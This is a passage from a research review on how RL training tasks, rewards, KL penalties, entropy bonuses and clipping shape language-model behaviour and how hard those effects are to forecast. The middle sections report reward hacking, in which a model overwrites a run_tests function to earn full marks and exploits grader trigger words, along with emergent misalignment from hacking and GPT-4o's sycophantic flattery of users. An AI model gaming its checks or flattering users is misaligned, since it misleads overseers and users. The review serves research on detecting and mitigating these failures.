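Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen saw a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any RL brings out its skills in those areas, while it has to learn other skills during RL. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because Qwen's developers have not released the pretraining data. If it is right, a forecaster might be able to tell from the base model which skills depend most on the choice of training tasks.

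The gap on unfamiliar skills can be very large. On newly generated logic-grid puzzles, the 7B model that the team trained on its full six-domain dataset scored 39%. Three other models, trained by RL from the same base on mathematics or a wider range of science and technical questions, scored 1% or less. The models also differed in other ways they were trained, but those differences probably don't explain a gap this large.

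The training tasks also changed the length of responses. Training on code, logic or tables made responses shorter, while training on mathematics or science made them longer. Responses to logic puzzles grew and then shrank in the mixed run, but shrank from the start in the logic-only run.

Even two sets of problems from the same subject can affect other skills differently. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B base for 200 steps on either all their mathematics problems or a harder subset. The best score during training on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, was 21.7% with the harder subset and 15.8% with all the problems. But the best score on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, was 73.1% with the harder subset and 82.3% with all the problems. HumanEval accuracy collapsed after about step 100 in the run on the harder subset, so the gap at the end was probably wider.

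### How large are the effects without a built-in trap?

The closest natural counterpart to Alice and Bob with full numbers is an experiment in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The team trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B separately on two mathematics datasets, with 10,000 examples each and identical settings. DeepScaleR contains conventional mathematics problems, and in Countdown the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Neither includes coding. The team then tested coding on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems.

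| RL started from | Training tasks | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 70.1% | 64.8% |
| Base | DeepScaleR | 82.0% | 39.2% |
| Base | Countdown | 23.8% | 35.4% |
| Base | Both | 66.5% | 62.0% |
| Instruct | None | 82.9% | 62.8% |
| Instruct | DeepScaleR | 78.1% | 53.6% |
| Instruct | Countdown | 79.9% | 61.2% |
| Instruct | Both | 80.5% | 54.4% |

When RL started from the base model, the choice between two mathematics datasets changed the HumanEval score by 58 points, close to the 63-point gap between the two runs in the artificial Alice and Bob experiment. When RL started from the instruction-tuned model, the same choice changed the score by about 2 points. Ordinary datasets can therefore produce a difference almost as large as the artificial one, but only if RL starts from the base model, which is not how most developers build products. The table has one score per recipe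 and no repeat seeds, so I would not read much into differences of a few points, but I would take the 58-point gap seriously.

These changes in score may not all reflect lost ability. DeepScaleR training raised one coding score by 12 points and lowered the other by 26, so it probably didn't simply make the model better or worse at programming. Li and colleagues also trained the base model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying. The trained model then scored 3%, 52% or 64% on MBPP, depending only on the prompt format. With the format that gave 64%, the puzzle training seems to have barely affected coding.

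Format can make transfer look better than it is as well. On an existing benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, the base model scored 0.3%. After RL on any of seven sets of mathematics, code or puzzle data it scored between 18% and 35%, but the instruction-tuned model scored 31.5% with no RL at all. The base model probably learned to present an answer that the grader could read. (The newly generated puzzles that Cheng and colleagues used must demand more than this, since models with plenty of RL on mathematics still failed them.)

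Format changes are still changes in behaviour, and they matter to a user whose coding assistant fails with one prompt style, even if the model still has the skill. But they suggest that ordinary RL tasks often change how a model responds more than what it can do, as also happened with Alice and Bob.

Instruction tuning did not remove every side effect. RL on another puzzle dataset, Logic Puzzle Baron, cut the instruction-tuned model's Countdown score from 24% to 2%. Training on Knights and Knaves raised accuracy on that task from 18% to 94% in the base model and from 10% to 99% in the instruction-tuned one.

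### What happens when developers mix tasks

Developers rarely train a product on a single kind of task, and mixing tasks usually reduces the side effects. In the table, adding DeepScaleR to Countdown restored most of the lost coding performance, even though the mixture contained no code. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the six-domain mixture matched or beat each single-domain run on tests from that run's domain. The mixture included all 3,000 examples from each domain, so no domain had less training data than in its single-domain run.

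For the Olmo 3 RL-Zero runs, Ettinger and colleagues applied RL directly to Olmo 3 Base, which had already gone through midtraining. They trained separately on mathematics, code and precise instruction following, and also did a mixed run that added general chat. Rewards improved across domains in the mixed run, but each domain improved less than it did when trained alone. The domains may interfere with one another, or each may receive fewer updates when it shares a run.

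As a control, the team trained Olmo 3 Base with random rewards, and its benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. By contrast, earlier work found that even random or wrong rewards can improve Qwen's mathematics. Some of the apparent transfer into mathematics may therefore be peculiar to Qwen, and forecasters should be wary of expecting it in other model families.

Training on a mixture of tasks can also have effects that couldn't be predicted from training on each task separately. Li and colleagues averaged HumanEval and MBPP into one coding score, which was 67.5% for the Qwen base model. RL on their mathematics data lowered it to 64.2%, and RL on their puzzle data raised it to 71.4%. The average of those two results is about 68%, but RL on both datasets together gave 44.9%. The puzzle-only run used different settings from the other two, including more passes through the data, so the tasks may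 not explain the whole gap. The result still suggests that measuring each environment separately and adding up the effects may be an unreliable way to predict the effect of a mixture.

### From test scores to conduct

There is less evidence about how the training tasks affect conduct. Ettinger and colleagues ran RL from the 7B Olmo 3 Think SFT checkpoint. Training only on precise instructions, such as word limits and required formats, raised scores on IFEval, which tests such instructions, but lowered scores on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of chat responses. Training on the full mixture produced similar IFEval scores and kept AlpacaEval scores high.

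They credit the language-model judge that scored the chat responses in the mixture. This points to a general difficulty in separating tasks from rewards, since a new kind of task usually brings its own grader. (The Alice and Bob experiment avoids the problem by using the same correctness reward for both labels.)

Beam provides the clearest natural case of a habit spreading beyond the training tasks. The habit appeared in the "alignment teacher", one of Reflection's two specialists, whose RL started from an SFT checkpoint. Its training included customer-service and personal-assistant tasks in which a simulated user often withheld information at the start, and some of these tasks explicitly required the model to ask follow-up questions. The team then noticed it asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. They reduced the problem by adding two graders that penalised this and related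 habits.

The mechanism looks much like the one in the Alice and Bob experiment. Asking questions earned reward in one setting, and the tendency spread to settings where those tasks gave no feedback on it. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't state how often the model asked unnecessary questions or compare it with a run that left the tasks out. SFT may also have started the habit, since it used the same kind of data, with collaboration and tool-use examples making up about 17% of the mixture. I think the account is credible, because the team had every reason to look for the cause and the fix worked, but it doesn't show how large the effect of the RL tasks was.

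Reflection also looked for something closer to Alice and Bob in the final model, which merges both specialists. The model might switch between the two specialists' behaviour depending on the apparent type of prompt, which the team calls "split-braining". When the team hid hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts, performance did not drop significantly. However, the models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment specialist. This dependence on the prompt is much milder than a refusal rate of 100%, and nobody built it in on purpose.

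## How much does the reward change the result?

To isolate the effect of the reward, an experimenter has to keep the checkpoint and the problems and change only which responses score well.

### One coding task, with and without a loophole

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces a coding environment with a loophole in its grading. The problems come from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and the grader checks each solution by calling a function named run_tests. If the model writes its own run_tests, that version replaces the real one, so the model can earn full marks with a function that checks nothing. The prompt includes the function's name but doesn't mention the loophole.

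Early experiments in this environment started RL from Qwen3-4B, which had already been post-trained. Before RL, it used the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of responses. Each update used a batch of 256 rollouts, so at first only about one batch in five would have contained such a response. Even so, in every run without a countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct solutions within about 100 updates. After 200 updates, the model hacked 79% of test problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

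The experimenters then left the loophole open and tried various detectors. They either penalised the rollouts that a detector flagged or discarded them before the update. One detector was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations.

| Training condition | Hacking afterwards |
|---|---|
| No RL | about 0% |
| Loophole closed | about 0% |
| Loophole open, no countermeasure | 79% |
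| Loophole open, perfect detector, penalty | about 0% |
| Loophole open, perfect detector, discard | 0.9% |
| Loophole open, detector 90% accurate, penalty | 15% |
| Loophole open, probe about 80% accurate, penalty | 0% |

The last five rows have the same checkpoint, problems and loophole, but the hacking rate ranges from zero to 79%, so no single forecast from the checkpoint could be right for all five.

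The 15% is an average over three seeds, and the model learned to hack in only one of them. In most runs with a detector, the model either did not learn to hack or reached a hacking rate of 40–60%.

A penalty fails when hacks still score above the batch average after it is applied. Most honest attempts at hard problems get little reward, so the average is low and a few undetected hacks can exceed it. This probably explains why catching most hacks mattered more than overall accuracy. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85–95% of hacks, and penalties based on its judgements still protected against hacking. However, the model was worse at coding because the judge also penalised many honest solutions.

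Discarding hacks worked slightly less well than penalising them, even with a perfect detector. Rollouts that solved the problem and also overwrote the tests didn't count as hacks, so they stayed in the batch and earned reward. Overwriting the tests therefore became more common, and some real hacks appeared along with it.

Reflection used a similar reward rule when training Beam, giving no reward to solutions judged to be hacks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. But a developer can also suppress hacking without changing the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, a KL penalty applied only to the model's predictions on the prompt kept hacking below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. So even a forecaster who knew the checkpoint, the tasks and the reward could be badly wrong.

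### Which flaws does RL exploit?

Many flaws in a reward do much less harm than others. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of imperfect graders in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that how often a grader makes errors matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. Suppose a grader accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, regardless of anything else about the response. The average reward gap between right and wrong answers then shrinks by a factor of

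$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If J is positive, the model should still learn, but more slowly. If J is zero, it should learn nothing, and if J is negative, it should get worse. In one experiment in the review, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. It reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% under accurate rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, so the damage from a given error rate also depends on the model.

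Grader errors that the model can trigger are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader also accepted wrong answers that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader. When the grader accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

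The size of the drop followed the product of the trigger's starting frequency and its advantage, which also determines growth in the simple policy-gradient equation. A forecaster could measure the frequency on the starting checkpoint, but couldn't calculate the advantage without the grader.

Some real flaws in the reward are harmless. In another study from the review, programming tests that accepted some incorrect solutions raised the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on held-out problems.

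The way a reward combines its parts can also create a loophole, even if each part seems sensible. In *What Broke & Why*, a search agent earned separate points for searching, citing sources and following the required format, and it could collect these points without answering correctly. Between updates 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of held-out questions answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum response length didn't fix the problem, which suggests that the reward caused it.

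### The same reward with a different instruction

So far, the measured behaviour has been something the grader scored directly. Rewarding a hack can also affect behaviour that the grader never sees.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarises the best-known example, from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. The Anthropic team took models from pretraining through to RL in coding environments that the company used in production. Models that discovered reward hacks there then misbehaved in tests unrelated to the coding tasks.

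MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable or even wanted. The grader rewarded the same hacks as before and only their description changed, but the hacking spread less to other misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model that hacks against its instructions learns more generally to ignore what people want, whereas a model that hacks with permission is doing as it was told. If so, a forecaster who knows which actions earn reward may still need to know how the prompt described them.

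The evidence from other settings is weaker. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested the idea outside Anthropic's production environments. A "please hack" prompt gave the highest average rate of misalignment, which seems to contradict the Anthropic result. But rates were low on every test except one, and the error bars were fairly wide, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

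The LeetCode experiments instead tested whether a model trained with an inoculation prompt still hacked once the experimenters removed the prompt. In some runs it rarely did, but in others it hacked almost as much as a model trained without inoculation. The prompt that reduced hacking the most also harmed coding performance the most. The continued hacking doesn't conflict with the Anthropic finding, since a model could keep hacking code without becoming worse in other ways.

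### Changing the reward in released models

Developers sometimes change a reward because they dislike the model it produced. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward covered only correct answers and the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed languages in its reasoning, which the reward did not discourage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese.

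For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. It's hard to say how much this reward reduced language mixing, because R1's RL also started from a different checkpoint. DeepSeek had first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, which would have reduced mixing anyway. If mixed-language solutions are slightly more likely to be right, the reward could also lower accuracy by discouraging them.

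The best-documented case in a widely used product is GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025. An update completed on 25 April made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

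The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI gives no results for the new reward alone, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed to the problem. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so changes to training, like mixtures of training tasks, can have combined effects that separate tests miss.

Forecasters would also have needed to know what to look for. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

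A smaller experiment supports the role of the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* includes a medical chat environment where sycophancy can earn reward, and Qwen3-4B learns to be sycophantic. The experimenters created this incentive deliberately, unlike OpenAI, which seems to have introduced one by accident.

### Why do random rewards sometimes work?

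A reward that contains no information can still raise a model's score, so the reward alone does not determine the result. A coin toss accepts half of wrong answers and rejects half of right ones, which makes J zero. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that coin-toss rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 percentage points. Accurate rewards raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding *incorrect* answers by 24.1, and rewarding only the right format by 13.8.

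In these results, random rewards produced about three-quarters of the improvement that accurate rewards did, and the format reward produced just under half. Someone who knew Qwen well could have predicted a good part of the gain without knowing which reward was used. This looks like a serious counterexample to the claim that training recipes matter.

The same rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2, so the explanation has to involve the starting model. Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes out a solution as a program without running it. Qwen2.5-Math did this in 65% of responses before RL, and its answers tended to be better when it did. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share to over 90%. On this account, RL amplified a behavior learned in pretraining, and the rewards did not help models that lacked a similarly useful one.

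#### The clipping explanation

Random rewards push each response up as often as down, so something else must make the common habit more frequent. Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause is GRPO's clipping rule. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set amount, typically 20%, the rule blocks further pushes in that direction but still allows pushes back.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, which would have to reach 1.02 to leave the top of the clipping band. Since that is impossible, clipping can limit decreases in this token's probability but not increases. A token at 0.5 can leave the band at either 0.4 or 0.6, so the two effects roughly cancel. Tokens that are already likely would therefore become more likely even when the reward is random.

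*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by switching clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still improved under random rewards, and some runs with clipping got worse. The paper also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because the larger part is random noise that averages out, and a small but consistent push could matter more. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found across many model families that clipping does make responses less varied under random rewards, but less variety doesn't guarantee better answers.

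Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, because a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. By their formula, if 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, accurate grading gives the correct ones a combined advantage of 3, and the expected damage from random grading is also 3, which leaves no net push towards correct answers. The argument may therefore explain why strong models train more steadily under random rewards, but not why their accuracy rises.

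#### Had Qwen already seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that MATH-500 problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Qwen model's completion rate was zero.

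They then trained the same Qwen base model under several rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Without leaked problems, the reward mattered a great deal. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation as the explanation for Qwen's gains from spurious rewards, and traces those gains to shortcuts inside the model's layers.

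Part of the original gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much worse when questions were in the official chat format. Most of the apparent improvement from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could reach without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later paper by the *Spurious Rewards* group, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any RL. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured their starting models badly.

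Leaked problems evidently can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, though. Chen and colleagues saw random rewards lift a Llama model from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 updates, before training became unstable. This model had been fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and they note signs of contamination in both its base model and R1, so the result doesn't rule out leaked problems as the cause. But a smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, did not make similar gains, even though it may have had the same leak.

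#### The answer depends on the checkpoint

The most informative experiments are in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B with either accurate or random rewards. It used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers. All the checkpoints came from pretraining or midtraining, before any supervised fine-tuning.

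| Checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, accurate rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | not given here | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Early midtraining | 13.5% | not given here | 26.8 points |

Early in pretraining, the choice of reward made no difference because the model couldn't learn the task from either accurate or random rewards. At the end of pretraining, the same base model, on the same problems, finished at about 82% with accurate rewards and 7% with random ones. Shortly into midtraining, random rewards also began to work, although unreliably. Four of the eight runs reached 59% to 77.5% and accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, which may be why Shao and colleagues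 often saw no benefit in OLMo 2.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether stronger checkpoints gain more only because they produce better rollouts. They stored rollouts with random rewards attached and trained two checkpoints on the same set, one from the end of pretraining and one from early midtraining. On rollouts from the pretrained checkpoint, the pretrained checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points and the midtrained one gained 4.5. On rollouts from the midtrained checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. The midtrained checkpoint learned more from the same data, so part of the difference must lie in its weights.

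The prompt also mattered. Another experiment replaced every question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. The instruction seems to have been enough to trigger mathematical habits that training could then strengthen.

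The starting weights matter more in these results than in the LeetCode experiments, but their effect is hard to see in the models' outputs before RL. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems before RL. Under the same accurate rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Mao and colleagues propose using a short period of random-reward RL to reveal such differences. That method requires training, and nobody has yet shown that static analysis of the two checkpoints' weights could have revealed the difference.

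## What do the KL penalty and entropy control change?

After choosing the tasks and the reward, a developer still has to decide how close to keep the policy to its starting point and how varied to keep its responses. The usual controls are the KL penalty, an entropy bonus and the clipping limits.

### How the controls work

The KL penalty compares the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model, token by token. A developer can keep the penalty's coefficient, β, fixed for the whole run, lower it in stages, or set it to zero, which also removes the need to run the copy.

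An entropy bonus rewards variety directly. The developer adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective. At one position in the text, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log \pi(a)$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token. If every token were a choice between two options with probabilities of 95% and 5%, the average entropy would be about 0.20. At 99.4% and 0.6%, it would be about 0.04. (In real text most tokens are nearly certain and a few are wide open, so the average hides a lot of variation.)

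Clipping matters when a recipe uses one batch of rollouts for several updates. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the rollout, and let A be the rollout's advantage. The token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

The clipping rule described earlier can set separate limits on how far a token's probability rises or falls. GRPO originally set both limits at 0.2, which lets a token at 1% rise to about 1.2% before the updates stop pushing it up. DAPO raises only the upper limit, so that the probabilities of rare tokens can rise further.

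### Why clipping changes entropy under random rewards

Clipping looks neutral, since it limits movement in both directions. Park and colleagues show why it isn't, using random rewards so that nothing else can move the entropy in a consistent direction:

1. Without clipping, the random pushes up and down cancel on average.
2. At most positions, a pretrained model is nearly sure of the next token. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before RL, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions.
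3. Such a dominant token has no room to rise by 20%, but rare tokens can easily rise or fall by that much, so clipping acts mostly on them.
4. The upper limit cancels further pushes up on rare tokens that have already risen, but pushes down continue. Rare tokens therefore lose probability on average, and entropy falls.
5. The lower limit cancels further pushes down on rare tokens that have already fallen. This protects them, and entropy rises.

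When both limits are 0.2, the upper limit has the larger effect, so entropy falls even though the reward contains no information.

The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate logit for every token in every context. To test the effect in a real network, the team took checkpoints from Qwen2.5-3B runs with accurate rewards, copied the weights and the optimiser's internal state, and made the same update with neither limit, one or both. On average, the lower limit raised entropy, and the upper limit reduced it by two to three times as much.

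In full runs with random rewards, entropy moved in the same directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With equal limits, it also fell in OLMo 2 1B Instruct, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen, unlike many of the accuracy gains from random rewards. Accurate rewards moved entropy in the same directions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. However, entropy fell in the Qwen model even without the upper limit, probably because learning to avoid wrong answers also narrows the policy.

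When the team repeated the random-reward experiment on a Qwen network with random weights instead of pretrained ones, entropy barely moved. The untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly, so the argument doesn't apply to it, because the argument relies on dominant tokens. The effect of this setting therefore depends on a property the model gets from pretraining, and a forecaster would need to know both the setting and that property.

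The clipping limits can also have no effect. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) set both to 0.2 but made only one update per batch, so every ratio was exactly 1 and the run logged no clipped tokens in 90 steps. The effect of the same published limits can therefore range from large to none, depending on how often a run reuses its rollouts.

Where clipping does act, it seems to change the range of a model's answers more than their average quality. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with accurate rewards, three times per setting. These are averages over four benchmarks:

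| Clipping | At least one of 32 attempts correct | Average accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 by five points without changing average accuracy. It may also reduce stability, since the standard deviation of average accuracy between runs on MATH-500, one of the benchmarks, was then 11 points, compared with 2 under the default. In a separate sweep of 15 combinations of limits on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, entropy correlated strongly with pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

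In the same sweep, entropy exploded when the lower limit was 0.1 but not when it was 0.15, regardless of the upper limit. A forecaster who had seen only the milder settings and assumed a smooth trend would not have predicted this abrupt change.

### One entropy bonus, two outcomes

The effect of an entropy bonus depends heavily on the training tasks, even though a bonus seems the most direct way to keep a policy varied. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the company Mistral trained its first reasoning models, compares two runs of a model with 3 billion parameters that used an entropy bonus with the same coefficient. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained on mathematics alone, but rose out of control when it trained on both mathematics and code.

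Mistral dropped the entropy bonus and relied on the upper clipping limit, which kept entropy up on mathematics and let it fall on the mixture. In the main run, which started from the instruction-tuned Mistral Medium 3, Mistral adjusted this limit between 0.26 and 0.28 to keep entropy stable. It used 0.3 for the smaller Magistral model, which had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples and started RL with much lower entropy.

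Adjustments like these make it harder to forecast from a planned recipe, because the developers chose some of the settings in response to how the run was going. Rastogi and colleagues also found that telling the model in the prompt to be "as casual and as long as you want" increased entropy.

### Is entropy the price of better performance?

If entropy always fell in step with improvement, a forecaster could use it as a kind of fuel gauge. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a relationship of this kind. They trained eleven open checkpoints from four model families with three RL algorithms and no KL penalty, and fitted the curve

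$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where R is performance on validation problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Cutting H from 0.4 to 0.2 raises R by 0.27a, and cutting it from 0.2 to zero raises it by another 0.22a. At that point R equals b − a, and the model has no entropy left to trade for performance.

In their runs, entropy had dropped by 73% after 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, and the models had by then made 76% of their eventual gains. On this account, a developer could estimate a and b early in a run and use them to predict the final score. This forecast would take little compute, but it would come from the training process rather than from the starting weights.

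The formula describes those runs well, but it is weaker evidence that losing entropy causes the improvement. Performance rose and entropy fell steadily throughout, and a smooth curve can usually be fitted to any two quantities that both change steadily over time.

Later work mostly doesn't support the formula as a general rule. The clipping results from Park and colleagues count against it, since recipes with very different entropy had similar average accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods of entropy control on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the methods' ranking by final score did not match their ranking by entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the smaller model still solved 61% of MATH-500 problems and the larger one 71%.

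Cui and colleagues also proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain updates on the tokens most responsible for the loss of entropy. *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the RL library verl, reports average gains over ordinary GRPO of 2.0% for a 7B model and 6.4% for a 32B model. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov had the best average score at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 60.8% at update 3,600 to 0.2% at update 4,000, as responses grew until they hit the length limit and the model almost stopped giving a final answer in the required format.

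*What Broke & Why* reports similarly mixed results in practice. One run kept its entropy but its accuracy zigzagged, while some others showed real improvement at low entropy. Entropy is probably still worth watching as a warning sign, but a forecaster can't use it to predict a score without knowing how the training recipe controls it.

### Should developers keep the KL penalty?

Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, trained models to answer questions by writing database queries. They ran RL twice from Gemma 4 E4B Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, once without a KL penalty and once with a penalty coefficient β of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that.

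Without the penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy levelled off. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 over the run, compared with a fall to 0.20 under the schedule. With the schedule, the model kept improving beyond step 100 and finished 2.09 points more accurate. That is about 32 of the 1,534 test questions, and Kakkar and colleagues give one result per schedule, so the change in entropy is more convincing than the gain in accuracy.

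Both runs had β = 0 from step 80 onwards, so they optimised the same objective from then on, but from different weights. The optimum formula would give the same answer for both. A forecaster therefore needs the whole schedule, including penalties the developer later switched off.

The starting model also matters. The 31B version of Gemma 4 began RL with an entropy of only 0.17, which fell to between 0.02 and 0.08. Kakkar and colleagues think this low entropy partly explains why the larger model gained less from RL, although it also started with higher accuracy and had less room to improve.

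Pu and colleagues made a wider comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B, which had already been through post-training, to carry out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that the model operates by writing code. The model attempted all 90 training tasks at each of 90 steps, normally with 32 rollouts per task. Each variant started from the same model and changed one part of the training recipe.

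| Change to the full recipe | Final entropy | Training reward | Held-out tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0.0001) | 0.217 | 0.997 | 79.5% |
| Partial credit in the reward | 0.194 | 0.999 | 77.7% |
| Different averaging of the loss | 0.140 | 0.994 | 74.1% |
| Hardest training tasks removed | 0.093 | 0.993 | 73.5% |
| No KL penalty | 0.038 | 0.984 | 72.5% |
| 8 rollouts per task instead of 32 | 0.156 | 0.931 | 63.1% |
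| Two updates per batch instead of one | 0.036 | 0.946 | 62.1% |

Every variant earned a training reward above 0.93 out of 1, but their scores on new tasks differed by up to 17 points. A developer could have learned very little about these differences from that reward. Removing the KL penalty lowered scores on new tasks by 7 points, about four times as much as changing the reward to give partial credit did.

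Pu and colleagues trained each variant only once, so the table can't separate the effect of each change from random variation between runs. They estimate that sampling during evaluation adds an error of about half a point, but they don't estimate how much results would vary if the training were repeated. Some variants also changed several things at once. Using 8 rollouts cut the total experience to a quarter, and making two updates per batch doubled the number of updates and halved the data behind each one. The no-penalty run also became numerically unstable, with gradients more than 100,000 times as large as in any other variant, so loss of variety may not be the only reason it did worse.

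With pass/fail rewards and β = 0.0001, the optimum formula would let training multiply the odds of success over failure by e^10,000, so the penalty places no real limit on the optimum. It may still matter late in training, when most groups contain only successes. Their advantages are zero, so only the penalty still acts on those prompts. This fits the timing, since the runs with and without the penalty learned almost identically for the first half of training, and entropy collapsed only after about step 70.

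Rastogi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion at Mistral. They found that a KL penalty "primarily hinders training", because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. They also tried comparing the policy with a moving average of its own recent weights, but found it simpler to adjust the upper clipping limit. Their main model rose from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024 with no penalty, so RL can work well without one. They didn't publish scores for a matching run with a penalty, so it's unclear how much a penalty would have lowered the model's score.

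Pu and colleagues suggest that the results disagree because the amount of fresh data differs, and that training can safely drop the penalty if it has plenty of new problems but not if it keeps reusing a small pool. Mistral had about 73,000 mathematics and coding problems, compared with 90 AppWorld tasks. But Kakkar and colleagues made a single pass through 6,601 questions, and the penalty still seemed to help, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

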